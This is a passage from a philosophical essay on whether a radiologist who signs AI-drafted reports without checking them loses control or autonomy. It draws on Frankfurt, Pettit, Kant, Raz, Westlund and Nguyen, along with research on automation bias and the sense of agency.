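Dual-mode cars are a harder case. They can steer and brake by themselves, but they need a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. In 2016 a driver died when his car, in autonomous mode, failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky. He still had control in one ordinary sense, because the car would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. But a driver who has stopped watching the road is not guiding the car, even when the road is empty and nothing goes wrong.

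A driver can also lose guidance without being complacent. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, point out that drivers with too little to do lose attention, so a driver may have control in name that he cannot exercise in practice. Such a driver may be prepared to intervene but unable to do so in time. Ben has the opposite problem, since he can read an X-ray but isn't prepared to. Guidance requires being both able and prepared to act, so the lack of it does not prove that anyone was complacent.

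### Goods that depend on what would happen

Ben could lack something worth having because of what he would have done in a situation that never arose. The political philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that several important goods depend in this way on what would happen in other circumstances. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes every day of his life, but Pettit holds that he is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he chose. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), Pettit extends the idea to friendship. A friend would help you even if it became inconvenient, so someone who helps only because it happens to suit him is not giving you friendship, although you get the same help.

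Matthew Kramer rejects this view of freedom. He imagines a giant who is strong enough to subjugate his neighbors but wants only to live quietly in a cave. Kramer thinks the giant's strength hardly affects their freedom because he is so unlikely to interfere. A defender of the risk-based account can say the same of Ben's disposition if an error is unlikely enough.

Pettit's idea is also hard to apply to Ben himself. It easily explains what Ana's patients have and Ben's patients lack, which is protection that would hold even if the software failed. But that protection benefits the patients. The slave himself lives at his master's mercy, whereas Ben's health doesn't depend on his reports. Pettit's examples make it plausible that control could be valuable even when nobody needs to use it, but Ben's critics still have to explain why Ben is worse off without it.

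### The idle intervener

Another objection comes from Frankfurt's own earlier work. In the usual version of an example from his 1969 article, a man called Black wants another man, Jones, to kill a third man, Smith. Black can manipulate Jones's brain, but he will do so only if Jones is about to decide against the killing. Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, but he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there. Frankfurt concluded that a person can be responsible for an action even if he could not have done otherwise.

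Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, argues that this example is incompatible with the theory of guidance, and he rejects the example rather than the theory. The example works only if Jones would have killed Smith either way. But if Black had taken over Jones's brain, Jones could not have adjusted or stopped his own movements. He would not have been guiding them, so under Frankfurt's later theory the killing would have been Black's action. Jones could therefore have avoided killing Smith, even if he could not have prevented Smith's death.

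Anyone who instead accepts the example has a reason to doubt the argument against Ben. Black was ready to intervene the whole time, but that didn't change what Jones was responsible for. If we should judge Jones by what he actually did, perhaps we should judge Ben by his 1,000 correct reports.

Carter (2023), in *The Coast is Not Clear*, recounts a similar case that the philosopher Alfred Mele has used against the coasting driver example. A mind-reading demon would paralyze the driver if he tried to intervene. The driver is willing to intervene but never needs to, so the demon does nothing. Mele concludes that the driver is coasting on purpose even though he is in no position to intervene.

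Fischer offers a good reply in *Responsibility and Self Expression*. He accepts that a person can act freely while a "fail-safe device" stands by to make sure that he does not choose otherwise, and he holds that guidance control is all the control that responsibility requires. To find out whether someone has it, we look at the process that produced the action and ask how that process would have responded to other reasons. Black and the demon are not part of the process. Without them, Jones would still be deciding for reasons and the driver would still be watching the road. But Ben's failure to look at the images is part of how he produced every report, and he would still not be looking if we removed everyone else from the hospital.

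The reply meets the objection, but it requires a small change to the first premise. A person who guides an outcome must be able to intervene as long as no outsider would stop him, though he need not be able to in every circumstance.

Responsibility is also different from control. A drunk driver can be responsible for a crash he can no longer prevent, because he chose to drink. In the same way, Ben can be responsible for reports whose accuracy he did not guide.

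### Being prepared and being able

Another of Mele's drivers, a reckless one, is more like Ben. He has decided to keep coasting no matter what. Mele thinks that he, too, is coasting on purpose, although he is not prepared to intervene.

Carter replies that "prepared" may only mean "able". Suppose the reckless driver sees his family standing in the road and brakes. He could have done this at any point, so in this lenient sense he was prepared all along. But Ben may then be prepared as well, since he is a trained radiologist and could have read any of the images. In the lenient sense, the argument's first premise survives Mele's case, but the second seems false. In the strict sense, where being prepared requires an intention to step in if necessary, the second premise is true of Ben, but Mele's driver may be a counterexample to the first.

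The argument can hold despite this, because it needs guidance only to explain control over a result. Mele claims that the reckless driver acts on purpose, and nobody denies that Ben signs on purpose. But a driver who would keep coasting whatever appeared in front of him does not control whether he runs someone over, even if he is acting on purpose.

Even in the lenient sense, Ben has little control. The driver in Carter's example brakes because he sees his family, and he sees them only because he is watching the road. Ben is not looking at the images, so nothing in them could change his mind. He has the general ability to read X-rays, but he cannot use it to check the report while he is signing without looking.

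### How much readiness is enough

Ana's control is limited because she does not check every draft. Suppose she checks one draft in ten and notices 60 percent of the errors in those she checks. If the software makes a single error during the year, she has only a 6 percent chance of catching it. But if a faulty update puts errors into 5 percent of drafts, she has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one in the next 1,000. On average, she would find the first after about 330 drafts, by which time about sixteen faulty reports would have gone out. Ana therefore has little control over any particular report but a good deal over whether the hospital keeps using bad software, while Ben has no control over either.

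Guidance therefore comes in degrees, and many radiologists will fall somewhere between Ana and Ben. This is compatible with the conceptual account, which holds only that a complacent disposition *lessens* self-governance. But a critic can ask how much readiness a person ought to have, and the natural answer is that it depends on the risk. A driver coasting across an empty salt flat does not need to be as alert as one on a mountain road. If risk determines how much guidance people need, the conceptual account appears to depend on the risk-based one.

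Its defenders can answer that how much control someone has is a separate question from how much he should have. A driver who falls asleep on the salt flat has lost control of the car, even if sleeping there is safe. We would measure a person's control by which faults he would catch, regardless of how likely those faults are.

I think this answer is right about the clear cases, but it does not give us a complete scale.

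One radiologist might catch many kinds of rare fault, while another catches only one common kind. To say which has more control, we would have to weigh the faults against each other, most obviously by how likely or harmful they are.

### The person and the machine together

Ben might also object that we should look for control in him and the software together, rather than in him alone. If an image had shown a tumour, the software would have put it in the draft, and Ben would have signed a report that mentioned it. Together they respond to what the images show, and if the software is good enough, they do so better than Ana does with her own eyes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves suggest treating autonomous systems as part of the process by which people make decisions.

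Using a machine can increase control. According to The Living Library, Di Nucci's book *The Control Paradox* observes that people often introduce new technology to gain more control over a task. *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (2014), a chapter by Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, argues that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines. A hospital whose error rate falls after it buys the software has gained control over the quality of its reports.

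That doesn't mean Ben has gained any control. Under the tracking condition, a system can be under human control without responding to its operator's reasons, as long as it responds to those of other relevant people, such as its designers. Suppose the supplier changes the software so that it no longer mentions very small nodules. The reports will change, and Ben will sign them without noticing. What he signs depends on the supplier's decisions about what belongs in a report, so the supplier has the control that Ben lacks.

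Ben could reply that he has accepted responsibility for the software and made it part of his own way of working. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. It uses the case of a chip that counters akrasia, or weakness of will, to argue that Fischer and Ravizza's theory has a gap, because a person can take responsibility for a mechanism that responds to reasons and still lack guidance control.

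Ben's position would be stronger if he had chosen the software carefully and would stop using it if he learned of a recall. He would then have some control over the arrangement, though still none over the individual reports.

### What the definition settles

The argument may look too easy. If guidance means readiness to intervene, and a complacent disposition is the lack of that readiness, then complacent people lack guidance by definition. Ben would not have intervened, so he was not ready to intervene, and we don't need a theory of action to see this.

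A definition can still be informative if it sorts cases the way we already do. Most people would say that the driver who stays awake is in control of the coasting car and the one who falls asleep is not, although the two cars move identically. Frankfurt's definition explains this judgment by capturing something people already meant by control, so the conclusion about Ben doesn't rest on an arbitrary use of the word.

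But the conclusion is only about guidance, while the conceptual account is about self-governance, so the argument also needs the premise that a person governs himself in a matter only if he guides its outcome. As it stands, this premise is false, because a train passenger does not guide the train but is no less self-governing for letting someone else drive.

The obvious fix is to limit the premise to matters that a person has taken on. The passenger never agreed to drive, but Ben agreed to review the reports and signs them as if he had reviewed them, so he fails to control something he took on. However, a defender of the risk-based account will ask why a radiologist's job should include guiding the reports, if not to protect patients. If that is the only reason, Ben's loss of control matters only when patients are at risk. The argument from control needs another reason to value guiding one's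 own work.

Even if Ben does lose some control, the loss is narrow. It concerns only the accuracy of the reports, and lasts only as long as he signs them without looking. It also doesn't come from automation as such, since Ana uses the same software. Handing over some decisions can even help a person control other parts of their life. Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, notes that self-driving cars would take decisions about speed and traffic away from their users, but would give them more time and energy for their own goals. Similarly, Ben may have used the hours he saved to learn the cello.

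### Feeling in control

Whether Ben guides his reports is also separate from whether he feels that he does. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions the "sense of agency". They can measure it by asking people directly or by using an effect called intentional binding. When people press a button and a tone follows, they tend to judge the interval as shorter if they pressed voluntarily than if something made their finger move.

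Berberian and colleagues (2012) used both measures in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Their participants supervised a simulated aircraft with different levels of autopilot. As automation increased, people reported feeling less in control, and the binding effect weakened. Le Goff and colleagues (2018) later found that people felt more in control of an automated system when it displayed what it was about to do.

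These results fit the idea that automation reduces control, but they do not establish it. Participants did less at the higher levels of automation and may simply have noticed this. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that people judge the interval as shorter even when a machine presses the button, which suggests that the binding effect depends at least partly on seeing one event as the cause of another. A display of the system's next move might make people readier to step in, or it might only reassure them.

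An experiment by Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) shows that people can feel more in control as their actual control falls. Participants used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. In one condition, the computer carried out all their commands. In the other, it ignored the mistaken ones, so the dot reached the square more easily but followed fewer of their commands. Participants reported a stronger sense of agency in the second condition, apparently because they were doing better at the task.

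Ben's year could mislead him in the same way. All his reports came out right, so he may well feel in charge of them. Ana, who spent the year looking for faults and found none, may feel that she contributed nothing.

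## Does following a machine against one's own judgement undermine autonomy?

The argument from control did not explain why guiding his own reports should matter to Ben, and not only to his patients. Other arguments start from the idea that a person governs himself by acting on his own judgement. Someone who acts on a machine's judgement instead may therefore lose some autonomy, even when the machine is right.

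### Letting others do the thinking

The idea that relying on outside guidance can undermine autonomy is much older than automation. In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant defines enlightenment as a person's emergence from "self-imposed nonage", or immaturity. Immaturity here is the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. His examples are relying on a book for one's understanding, a pastor for one's conscience, and a physician for one's diet. The immaturity is self-imposed if the person has enough understanding but is too lazy or timid to use it.

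Kant objects to letting a book or a physician replace one's own judgement, not to the quality of their advice. He even expects people to make mistakes when they start to think for themselves, as children fall a few times before they learn to walk. Better advice would therefore not resolve his objection, which makes it an early argument similar to the conceptual account.

*Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter for the Oxford Handbook of Kant, distinguishes two ways of being immature. One person doesn't use his own understanding at all. He takes over other people's conclusions without grasping the reasons for them, like a toddler whose baby walker holds him upright. Another person can work out the reasons himself but still lets someone steer him, like a child who can walk but whose guardian holds him by leading strings. Ben resembles the toddler, because he doesn't know what in the images supports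 his reports. A radiologist who reaches a conclusion from an image and then signs a draft that contradicts it is more like the child in leading strings.

Taken literally, this standard condemns far too many people. *Kant on Enlightenment* calls the blanket rejection of paid experts too drastic, but finds it more reasonable to say that people should not hand over their conscience. Ben is himself an expert, and other doctors rely on him to read X-rays. A principle that counts him as immature for trusting the software should not also count them as immature for trusting him.

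Kant also allowed for obedience at work. An officer on duty must follow his orders, and a pastor must preach what his church teaches, as long as both may publish their criticisms as scholars. If a public hospital ordered its radiologists to sign drafts unread, Kant might have let Ben obey and then write an article against the practice. But Ben had no such order, and he had agreed to review the reports, so using his own understanding was part of the job.

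### Deferring to a will and deferring to a judgement

Modern philosophers often discuss deference through an example from Thomas Hill's 1973 article "Servility and Self-Respect". The Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. Nobody forces her, and she is happy and proud to serve him. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) recalls suggesting that servile people fail to appreciate their equal basic rights because they are unaware of them or value them too little. Philosophers dispute whether the wife also lacks autonomy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* lists her among the "hard cases".

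Hill's diagnosis doesn't fit Ben well. A person can think a calculator is better at arithmetic without thinking it has higher moral standing than he does.

Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, argues that the wife's deference necessarily reduces her autonomy, even if she chose it freely. The wife treats the fact that her husband wants something as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. A robber's victim likewise has a strong reason to do what the robber demands, whether that is handing over his wallet or standing on one leg. The victim has this reason because of a threat, whereas the wife supplies it herself, but in both cases another person's will governs what they do.

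Garnett views deference to experts differently. Suppose a doctor tells her patient to take medicine X, and the patient then discovers that she has a grudge against him and actually thinks medicine Y is best for his condition. If he still wants to defer to her expertise, he should take Y. He is relying on her judgement, so what she wants is irrelevant. Garnett accepts that deference to someone's judgement can sometimes undermine autonomy too, but doesn't try to say when.

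A radiologist who follows software is closer to the patient than to the wife, because software has no wants of its own. The argument that deference inherently lessens autonomy therefore doesn't apply to him.

Following a machine against one's own judgement may undermine autonomy when institutions pressure people to do so. Jovchevski and colleagues mention NarxCare, a system that estimates whether patients are misusing opioids. Doctors who prescribe more than it recommends may be labelled "overprescribers" and could lose their licences. Like a robber's victim, such a doctor has a weighty reason to comply, whatever the system recommends. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom preferred to use risk-assessment tools they did not consider particularly reliable, because the tools reduced their own professional risk. When these people follow a machine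 against their own judgement, they don't do so out of excessive trust, so Jovchevski and colleagues blame the institutions and do not count this as automation bias.

### Answering for one's commitments

The philosopher Andrea Westlund has a different explanation of what a wholly deferential person lacks. She holds that autonomy requires a disposition to hold oneself "answerable to external critical perspectives" on the commitments that guide one's actions (quoted in Benson 2011, *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*). An autonomous person must feel that she owes a reply to fair criticism of how she lives, though she need not win every argument.

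Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, holds that only "deep" deference undermines autonomy. A deeply deferential wife treats any challenge to her way of life as a question for her husband to answer. Westlund holds that a wife who is just as obedient can be autonomous if she is willing to discuss why she lives that way and open to finding that she was wrong.

The two wives differ in this way even if nobody challenges either of them. Westlund says that how people would respond in other circumstances matters to their autonomy, and she distinguishes a person whom nobody has challenged from one who would not answer if challenged. Her condition has the form that the conceptual account needs, because a person who lacks the disposition to answer challenges necessarily lacks autonomy, even if nothing ever tests it.

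But the disposition to answer differs from the disposition to check. Suppose a surgeon phones Ben to ask why a report describes a lung as clear. Ben might say that the software found this and that the surgeon should ask the supplier. He would then be treating himself as merely passing on the result, which is close to deep deference. Or he might say, "I didn't read that image. I rely on the software because it makes fewer mistakes than I do, and I'm willing to defend that." He would still be unable to answer for the report, but he would be answering for his policy of relying on the software, even though he checks as little as in the first case.

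A defender of the conceptual account could insist that Ben must be able to answer for every report. His job may well require that, but Benson notes that Westlund does not expect autonomous people to justify everything they do on demand. On Westlund's view, then, complacency undermines autonomy only in people who also don't see why they rely on the machine as a question for them to answer.

John Christman has suggested that such people lack only the ability to sort through reasons. Westlund replies that a deeply deferential person may have this ability but not hold herself to using it. If she is right, Ben's medical training does not settle whether he is autonomous. Garnett, however, regards poor answers as a symptom of deference. Some deferential people know exactly what they are doing and why, and Garnett thinks they still lose autonomy because someone else's will rules them.

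### Evidence ignored and evidence overridden

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In *weak* automation bias, a person follows the machine without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In *strong* automation bias, the person sees that evidence and follows the machine anyway.

Their main example is an experienced radiologist, whom we can call Carl. His software classifies a lung nodule as benign, which would mean sending the patient home without follow-up. Carl notices that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily. He knows both are established warning signs and judges that the nodule is probably not benign. But he believes the software is a better authority than he is, so he sends the patient home.

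For either form of bias, the contrary evidence must be accessible, meaning that someone with the expertise the role calls for could recognize, with optimal effort, that it contradicts the machine. Evidence does not count as accessible if workload or bad design puts it out of practical reach.

Jovchevski and colleagues treat weak bias mainly as negligence, which is a risk-based criticism. Their autonomy argument concerns strong bias, although they say a separate argument about the duty to exercise judgement also applies to weak bias to some degree.

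This is awkward for the conceptual account, because complacency is much closer to weak bias. The paper describes the operator who didn't look as negligent, and says that Carl, who did look, loses autonomy. Ben falls outside both categories, since no image contradicted his drafts. Jovchevski and colleagues also say that deference to machines isn't inherently wrong, and can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that people cannot verify or could verify only very slowly. Anyone using their arguments against Ben would have to extend them.

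### Acting against one's own belief

Two of the arguments by Jovchevski and colleagues rely on a *procedural* view of autonomy. On this view, whether a person acts autonomously depends on how his beliefs and desires arose and how they fit together, not on their content. Almost everyone holds some inconsistent beliefs, so the consistency requirement has to be modest. Jovchevski and colleagues follow Christman in excluding only "manifestly inconsistent" beliefs or desires, meaning ones the person could easily call to mind and recognize as incompatible.

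Applied to Carl, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person does not act autonomously if manifestly inconsistent beliefs guide his action.
2. Carl believes that the nodule is probably not benign, which implies that he should order a follow-up.
3. He sends the patient home because he believes that the software knows better.
4. His action therefore conflicts with a belief that he could easily call to mind, so he does not act autonomously.

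The argument doesn't depend on an error, because Carl acted against his own judgement even if the nodule turns out to be harmless. So it shows that autonomy is necessarily lost in the cases it covers. But Jovchevski and colleagues say that it covers only people who are sufficiently confident in their own assessment. Someone who is undecided and trusts the software more than himself may be doing what his deliberation supports when he follows it.

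Even Carl may be more consistent than he looks. He can believe that the image suggests cancer and also that the software's verdict outweighs the image, just as someone can see dark clouds and still believe a reliable forecast of a dry day. Suppose that Carl would put the chance of cancer at 70 percent from the image and the patient's history alone. Suppose also that the software classifies 95 percent of cancerous nodules and 95 percent of harmless ones correctly, and that its errors have nothing to do with the signs he noticed. Once it has classified the nodule as benign, the chance of cancer is

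(0.7 × 0.05) ÷ (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 11 percent.

Carl would be right to change his mind and believe that the nodule is probably benign. He would have used the software as evidence, and the belief would be his own.

Sending the patient home is different, because an 11 percent chance of cancer is more than enough reason for another scan, and Carl presumably knows this. If he discharges the patient anyway, he acts against his own judgement of what he should do, all things considered. This version of the argument is convincing, but it applies only to people who follow the machine further than their own trust in it justifies.

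It does not apply to Ben, because he formed no opinion about the images for his signature to conflict with. If inconsistency were the only threat to autonomy, Carl could have protected his autonomy by not looking at the images.

### Trusting the machine more than oneself

The main objection to treating deference as a loss of autonomy is that a person may have good reasons to trust a tool more than himself. If he defers because he judges the tool to be better, he is still acting on his own judgement. The best-known version of this idea is Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which holds that people can sometimes follow their own reasons better by obeying someone else.

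A reviewer of the paper by Jovchevski and colleagues used the objection to question whether strong bias exists. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment who gave up correct estimates may just have been unsure of themselves and deferred rationally. If so, only people who are sure the machine is wrong and follow it anyway would show strong bias, and there may be very few of them.

In reply, Jovchevski and colleagues point out that whether someone trusts a system too much depends on the system's actual abilities, which don't change with the person's self-confidence. They also describe a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. His software labels the applicant high-risk. He knows that its data contain too few people with this type of income, yet he defers to it because it has generally served him well. Although he is unsure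 of himself, he is still biased, because he had good reason to trust the software less in this case.

The reply shows that an unsure person can be biased, but not that every biased person lacks autonomy. Suppose a supplier's trials overstate the accuracy of its software through an honest mistake. A radiologist who studies the trials carefully and defers accordingly will trust the software too much, even though she reached her decision properly. The loan officer, by contrast, ignores something he knows, and that would be true even if the applicant later defaulted and the software turned out to be right.

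The second procedural argument, from Jovchevski and colleagues, draws on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's idea that autonomy involves being able to examine one's motives critically and change them. They say it also requires being able to revise one's beliefs when the evidence calls for it. A user's trust in a system depends on his beliefs about whether its individual answers were correct. If he keeps seeing evidence against its answers and his trust stays the same, there is reason to suspect that he does not hold that trust autonomously.

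One mistake does not require Carl to change his mind, since even an excellent system makes some. Jovchevski and colleagues accept this, but they argue that continued deference becomes hard to justify as counter-evidence accumulates. To see how quickly this can happen, suppose Carl is 95 percent sure that his software gets 1 percent of drafts wrong, and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it gets 10 percent wrong. He then checks 100 drafts thoroughly.

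| Errors found in 100 drafts | Chance that the software is the bad one |
|---|---|
| 1 | less than 0.01% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 7 | 99% |

If the software has made only one error, Carl should trust it more than he did before, because a bad system would probably have made about ten by now. If it has made seven, he should be almost certain that it is bad. If he trusts it just as much after seven errors as after one, he can no longer say that he defers because he has weighed the evidence.

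Even then, Jovchevski and colleagues conclude only that there is reason to question whether he is adequately exercising his capacity to revise beliefs. The argument identifies a pattern that makes a loss of autonomy likely, and only in people who have repeatedly encountered counter-evidence. It cannot show that a particular act of deference lacks autonomy.

Ben has seen no errors. He might well lower his trust if he saw seven, but he never looks where he would see them. One could extend the argument to him by saying that a person doesn't exercise the capacity to revise a belief if he cuts himself off from the relevant evidence. This goes further than Jovchevski and colleagues do, but it would give the conceptual account an argument that applies in a year without errors.

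The extension still doesn't show that someone loses autonomy just by failing to check. If an independent auditor sent Ben the software's error rate every month, and he would stop using it when the rate rose, his trust would respond to evidence even if he never opened an image. Whether his trust is cut off from the evidence depends on whether he would learn of errors in other ways and act on them.

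### Regarding oneself as an authority

On a *substantive* view, autonomy also depends on what people believe about themselves or on their position in society. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) illustrates the difference with the philosopher Marina Oshana's example of a woman who has thought carefully about her subservient marriage and finds it wholly satisfying. She seems to meet the procedural conditions, but she has no say in important decisions about her life, so Oshana denies that she is autonomous.

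The substantive argument in Jovchevski and colleagues is that a person acts autonomously only if he regards himself as a legitimate authority on the decisions he makes with the machine. On this view, deferring to the machine despite the evidence in front of him is a sign that he no longer regards himself that way.

They trace the loss of this attitude to how organizations use automation. People tend to see a computer's output as objective. In one experiment, 84 students judged the same advice to be more objective and rational when they thought it came from a computer. Some employers demand a lengthy justification from anyone who departs from a recommendation, which discourages disagreement. Employees also get less practice at forming their own judgements and may become less confident in them. Each success by the machine gives them another reason to rely on it.

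Jovchevski and colleagues consider this argument stronger than the procedural ones, which cover fewer cases or need extra conditions. It does cover more people, but it ties deference to a loss of autonomy more loosely. If autonomy includes regarding oneself as an authority, anyone who lacks that attitude necessarily lacks some autonomy. But a person can defer and still have that attitude, as Carl does if he believes he has every right to overrule the software and chooses not to. The paper concludes only that deference "may indicate" a workplace that weakens people's standing as decision-makers. At most, this makes a loss of autonomy likely, and because the process is gradual and causal, the argument supports the erosion account more than the conceptual one.

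The claim that autonomy requires this attitude is also open to dispute. Garnett argues that such theories must explain why people with a bad attitude fail to govern themselves, rather than merely governing themselves badly. Benson explains this in part by arguing that people who think they are not competent or worthy to answer for their actions will not put themselves in a position to do so. Westlund agrees that a severe lack of confidence could undermine autonomy in this way, but adds that overconfidence could too, since it may stop people from listening to criticism. Westlund is also reluctant to make autonomy depend on any specific belief about oneself, because human psychology is too complicated.

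It also matters whether a person thinks she lacks expertise or lacks the authority to decide. A patient can accept that her surgeon knows far more than she does and still regard the decision about the operation as hers. A radiologist can likewise believe that the software reads images better than she does and still regard it as her decision whether to sign the report. Neither has stopped seeing herself as the one who decides, as she would if she thought the decision belonged to the surgeon or the software.

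Complacent people need not have given up either. In Kawall's analysis, they think too highly of themselves, whereas the substantive argument is about people who have come to think too little of their own judgement. Ben could be signing reports unread while fully confident in his authority as a radiologist.

### Competence and authenticity

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) gives an account of autonomy that covers people who have seen no contrary evidence. It applies the two familiar conditions of autonomy, competence and authenticity (having values of one's own), within a particular area of skill, such as diagnosis. Buijsman is also an author of the later paper on automation bias.

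Competence depends partly on knowing when a tool has stopped working. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and a radiologist running an MRI scan can see when a patient's failure to hold his breath will make the image unreliable. AI systems rarely give such signals and can be confidently wrong. Buijsman and colleagues argue that this interferes with metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. Users feel certain when they should feel doubt, so they can't reliably tell when their decisions serve their aims.

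A driver with a broken fuel gauge can't tell from it whether the tank is empty, even when the tank is full. Likewise, the users' inability to recognize an error doesn't depend on one occurring. This argument therefore applies to Ben's year, and it supports the claim that users necessarily lose competence wherever they have no way to recognize failures. But this loss comes from the tool, not from complacency. Ana has the same software and gets no more warnings than Ben, but she partly makes up for this by comparing drafts with images, which Ben is not disposed to do. Better warnings would help him only if he paid attention to them.

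A person can lose authenticity without knowing it. Buijsman and colleagues describe a hiring manager who uses AI to cut 250 applications to a shortlist of five or six. She is committed to treating candidates fairly, but if the filter is biased, she acts against her own values. Carl at least knew he was departing from his own assessment. Ben could be in the manager's position if his supplier had set the software to give fewer false alarms but miss more tumours, when he would have preferred the opposite.

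Buijsman and colleagues also worry that values themselves may shift. They propose that a change in a person's values can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise the person cannot judge whether it fits who they are. In an experiment by Jakesch and co-workers, people wrote about whether social media is good for society with help from an AI model biased towards one side. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards the model's side. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30 percent when it didn't. This shows that a machine can influence opinions unnoticed, but not that such influences build up over years into a change of values, which Buijsman and colleagues put forward as a hypothesis. Whether they do is a causal question, so their argument shows at most that a loss of authenticity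 is likely.

Buijsman and colleagues do not think every loss of autonomy is a problem. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have lost nothing important if she produces better code with an assistant than she did alone. They consider losses in decision-making and in control over one's values much more serious. Reading an X-ray is partly a technical skill, like programming, and partly a decision about a patient. Ben could say that he gave up some autonomy over individual images to get the more accurate reports he wanted all along.

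## Can relying without checking be a way of governing oneself?

Whether Ben can defend trading control for accuracy may depend on how he came to stop checking, which the case leaves open. Suppose two versions of him. Ben the planner spent his first few months comparing every draft with its image and found that the software made fewer mistakes than he did. He then decided to stop checking, except on types of scan for which he had too little evidence, and he reviews that decision every quarter. Ben the drifter checked most drafts at first, then a few, then none, without ever deciding to stop.

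The planner and the drifter both sign drafts unread, so on an ordinary working day nobody could tell them apart. If signing unread in itself lessens self-governance, the planner has lost as much of it as the drifter. But there are several arguments that a person can stop checking and still be in charge of what he does.

### Deferring for one's own reasons

Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify a person in subjecting his will to someone else's. His answer is the "service conception", on which an authority is legitimate because of what it does for the people who follow it. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its two main conditions:

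- **The normal justification thesis.** A person follows the reasons that already apply to her better if she lets the authority guide her than if she tries to follow those reasons directly.
- **The independence condition.** In the matter concerned, it is better to follow those reasons well than to decide for oneself.

Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well, and has no strong views about slides, does better to leave such rules to the board. The ban replaces her own list of pros and cons instead of being added to it, which Raz calls preemption.

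It can make sense to set one's own opinion aside entirely instead of giving it some weight. Suppose that each image either shows a fracture or does not, and that out of 1,000 images the software gets 20 wrong and Ben alone would get 60 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 78 images, and the software will be right on 59 of them. Ben makes 60 mistakes if he overrules the software whenever they disagree, but only 20 if he always defers. To do better than that, he would need some way to pick out the 19 disagreements in which he is right.

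Preemption limits what a person acts on, so Ben could still look at the images. But in the draft *Reason & Reasons* (2007), Raz also argues that people can have conclusive reasons not to reason about something, and that deliberating for too long can be irrational. If looking takes time and would never change what Ben ought to do, he has a good reason not to look.

Robert Paul Wolff takes the opposite view in *In defence of anarchism* (1970). He holds that people have a duty to be autonomous, which means making the final decision about what they should do. An autonomous person may do what someone tells him, but never just because that person told him to. On a sinking ship, he might follow the captain's orders because everyone else is following them and confusion would get people killed. He isn't obeying the captain, since he would do the same if a passenger had started giving orders and the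 others had listened.

By this test, the planner does not obey his software, because he follows it for its record and would follow a colleague or a rival program with an equally good one. The drifter, by contrast, signs a draft merely because it is there.

Yet Wolff is stricter about experts. He says that when he puts himself in his doctor's hands, he gives up his autonomy in matters of health. He considers this reasonable, and even wonders whether keeping one's autonomy is ever reasonable in a world of technical expertise, but he still counts giving it up as a loss. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) similarly argues that even if Raz's service conception answers Wolff, it does so by letting one aspect of our autonomy give way to another. *Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality* (2019) goes further and claims that Raz's idea of legitimate authority is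 incompatible with a plausible conception of rationality and autonomy.

A defender of the conceptual account can therefore grant that the planner defers for excellent reasons. The defender claims only that the planner governs himself less in the matter concerned, and such a loss can be worth accepting. But if the planner's loss is well worth accepting, it is hard to see why anyone should object to how he works.

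The independence condition suggests that the loss would matter more in choices like whom to marry, since most people would rather choose their own spouse than have an expert choose a slightly better one. Moral questions may be similar, and *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* compares Wolff's objection to obedience with an objection to taking moral beliefs on someone else's word. Placani adds that people may be unable to compare the value of being right with the value of deciding for themselves. Diagnosing a broken bone is an easier case, because the patient needs a correct answer and has no interest in whether Ben reached it by himself.

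Raz's theory also supports the planner's reliance more than the drifter's. According to Placani, the theory requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. The planner has formed such a belief. The drifter could have done so by comparing some drafts with their images, but he never did. If the software is better than he is, he is doing what his reasons support, but he can't claim that this is why he does it.

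### Trust as an end to questioning

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that we can trust objects such as a rope, a phone or the ground, although philosophers usually reserve trust for people and say that we merely rely on objects. To trust something in this sense is to be disposed not to question whether it will do its job. A person who trusts this way accepts that the thing will work, and also tends to set aside questions about whether to accept this.

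A novice climber may have every reason to think the rope will hold and still worry about it halfway up the wall. One training method has climbers jump off repeatedly until falling bores them. The novice and the expert rely on the rope equally, but only the expert trusts it, which leaves her free to think about the climb.

This is almost exactly a complacent disposition, but Nguyen considers it indispensable. People have too little attention to question everything they depend on, including their own minds. Someone who decides in the morning to cook a stir-fry buys the ingredients in the evening, trusting his memory and his earlier decision. Nguyen and his spouse keep a shared shopping list on their phones, and whichever of them is at the store buys what is on it without asking who added what or why. By not questioning the list, they give it a role in their actions much like that of memory.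 Nguyen concludes that trust is a way to integrate outside things into one's own agency.

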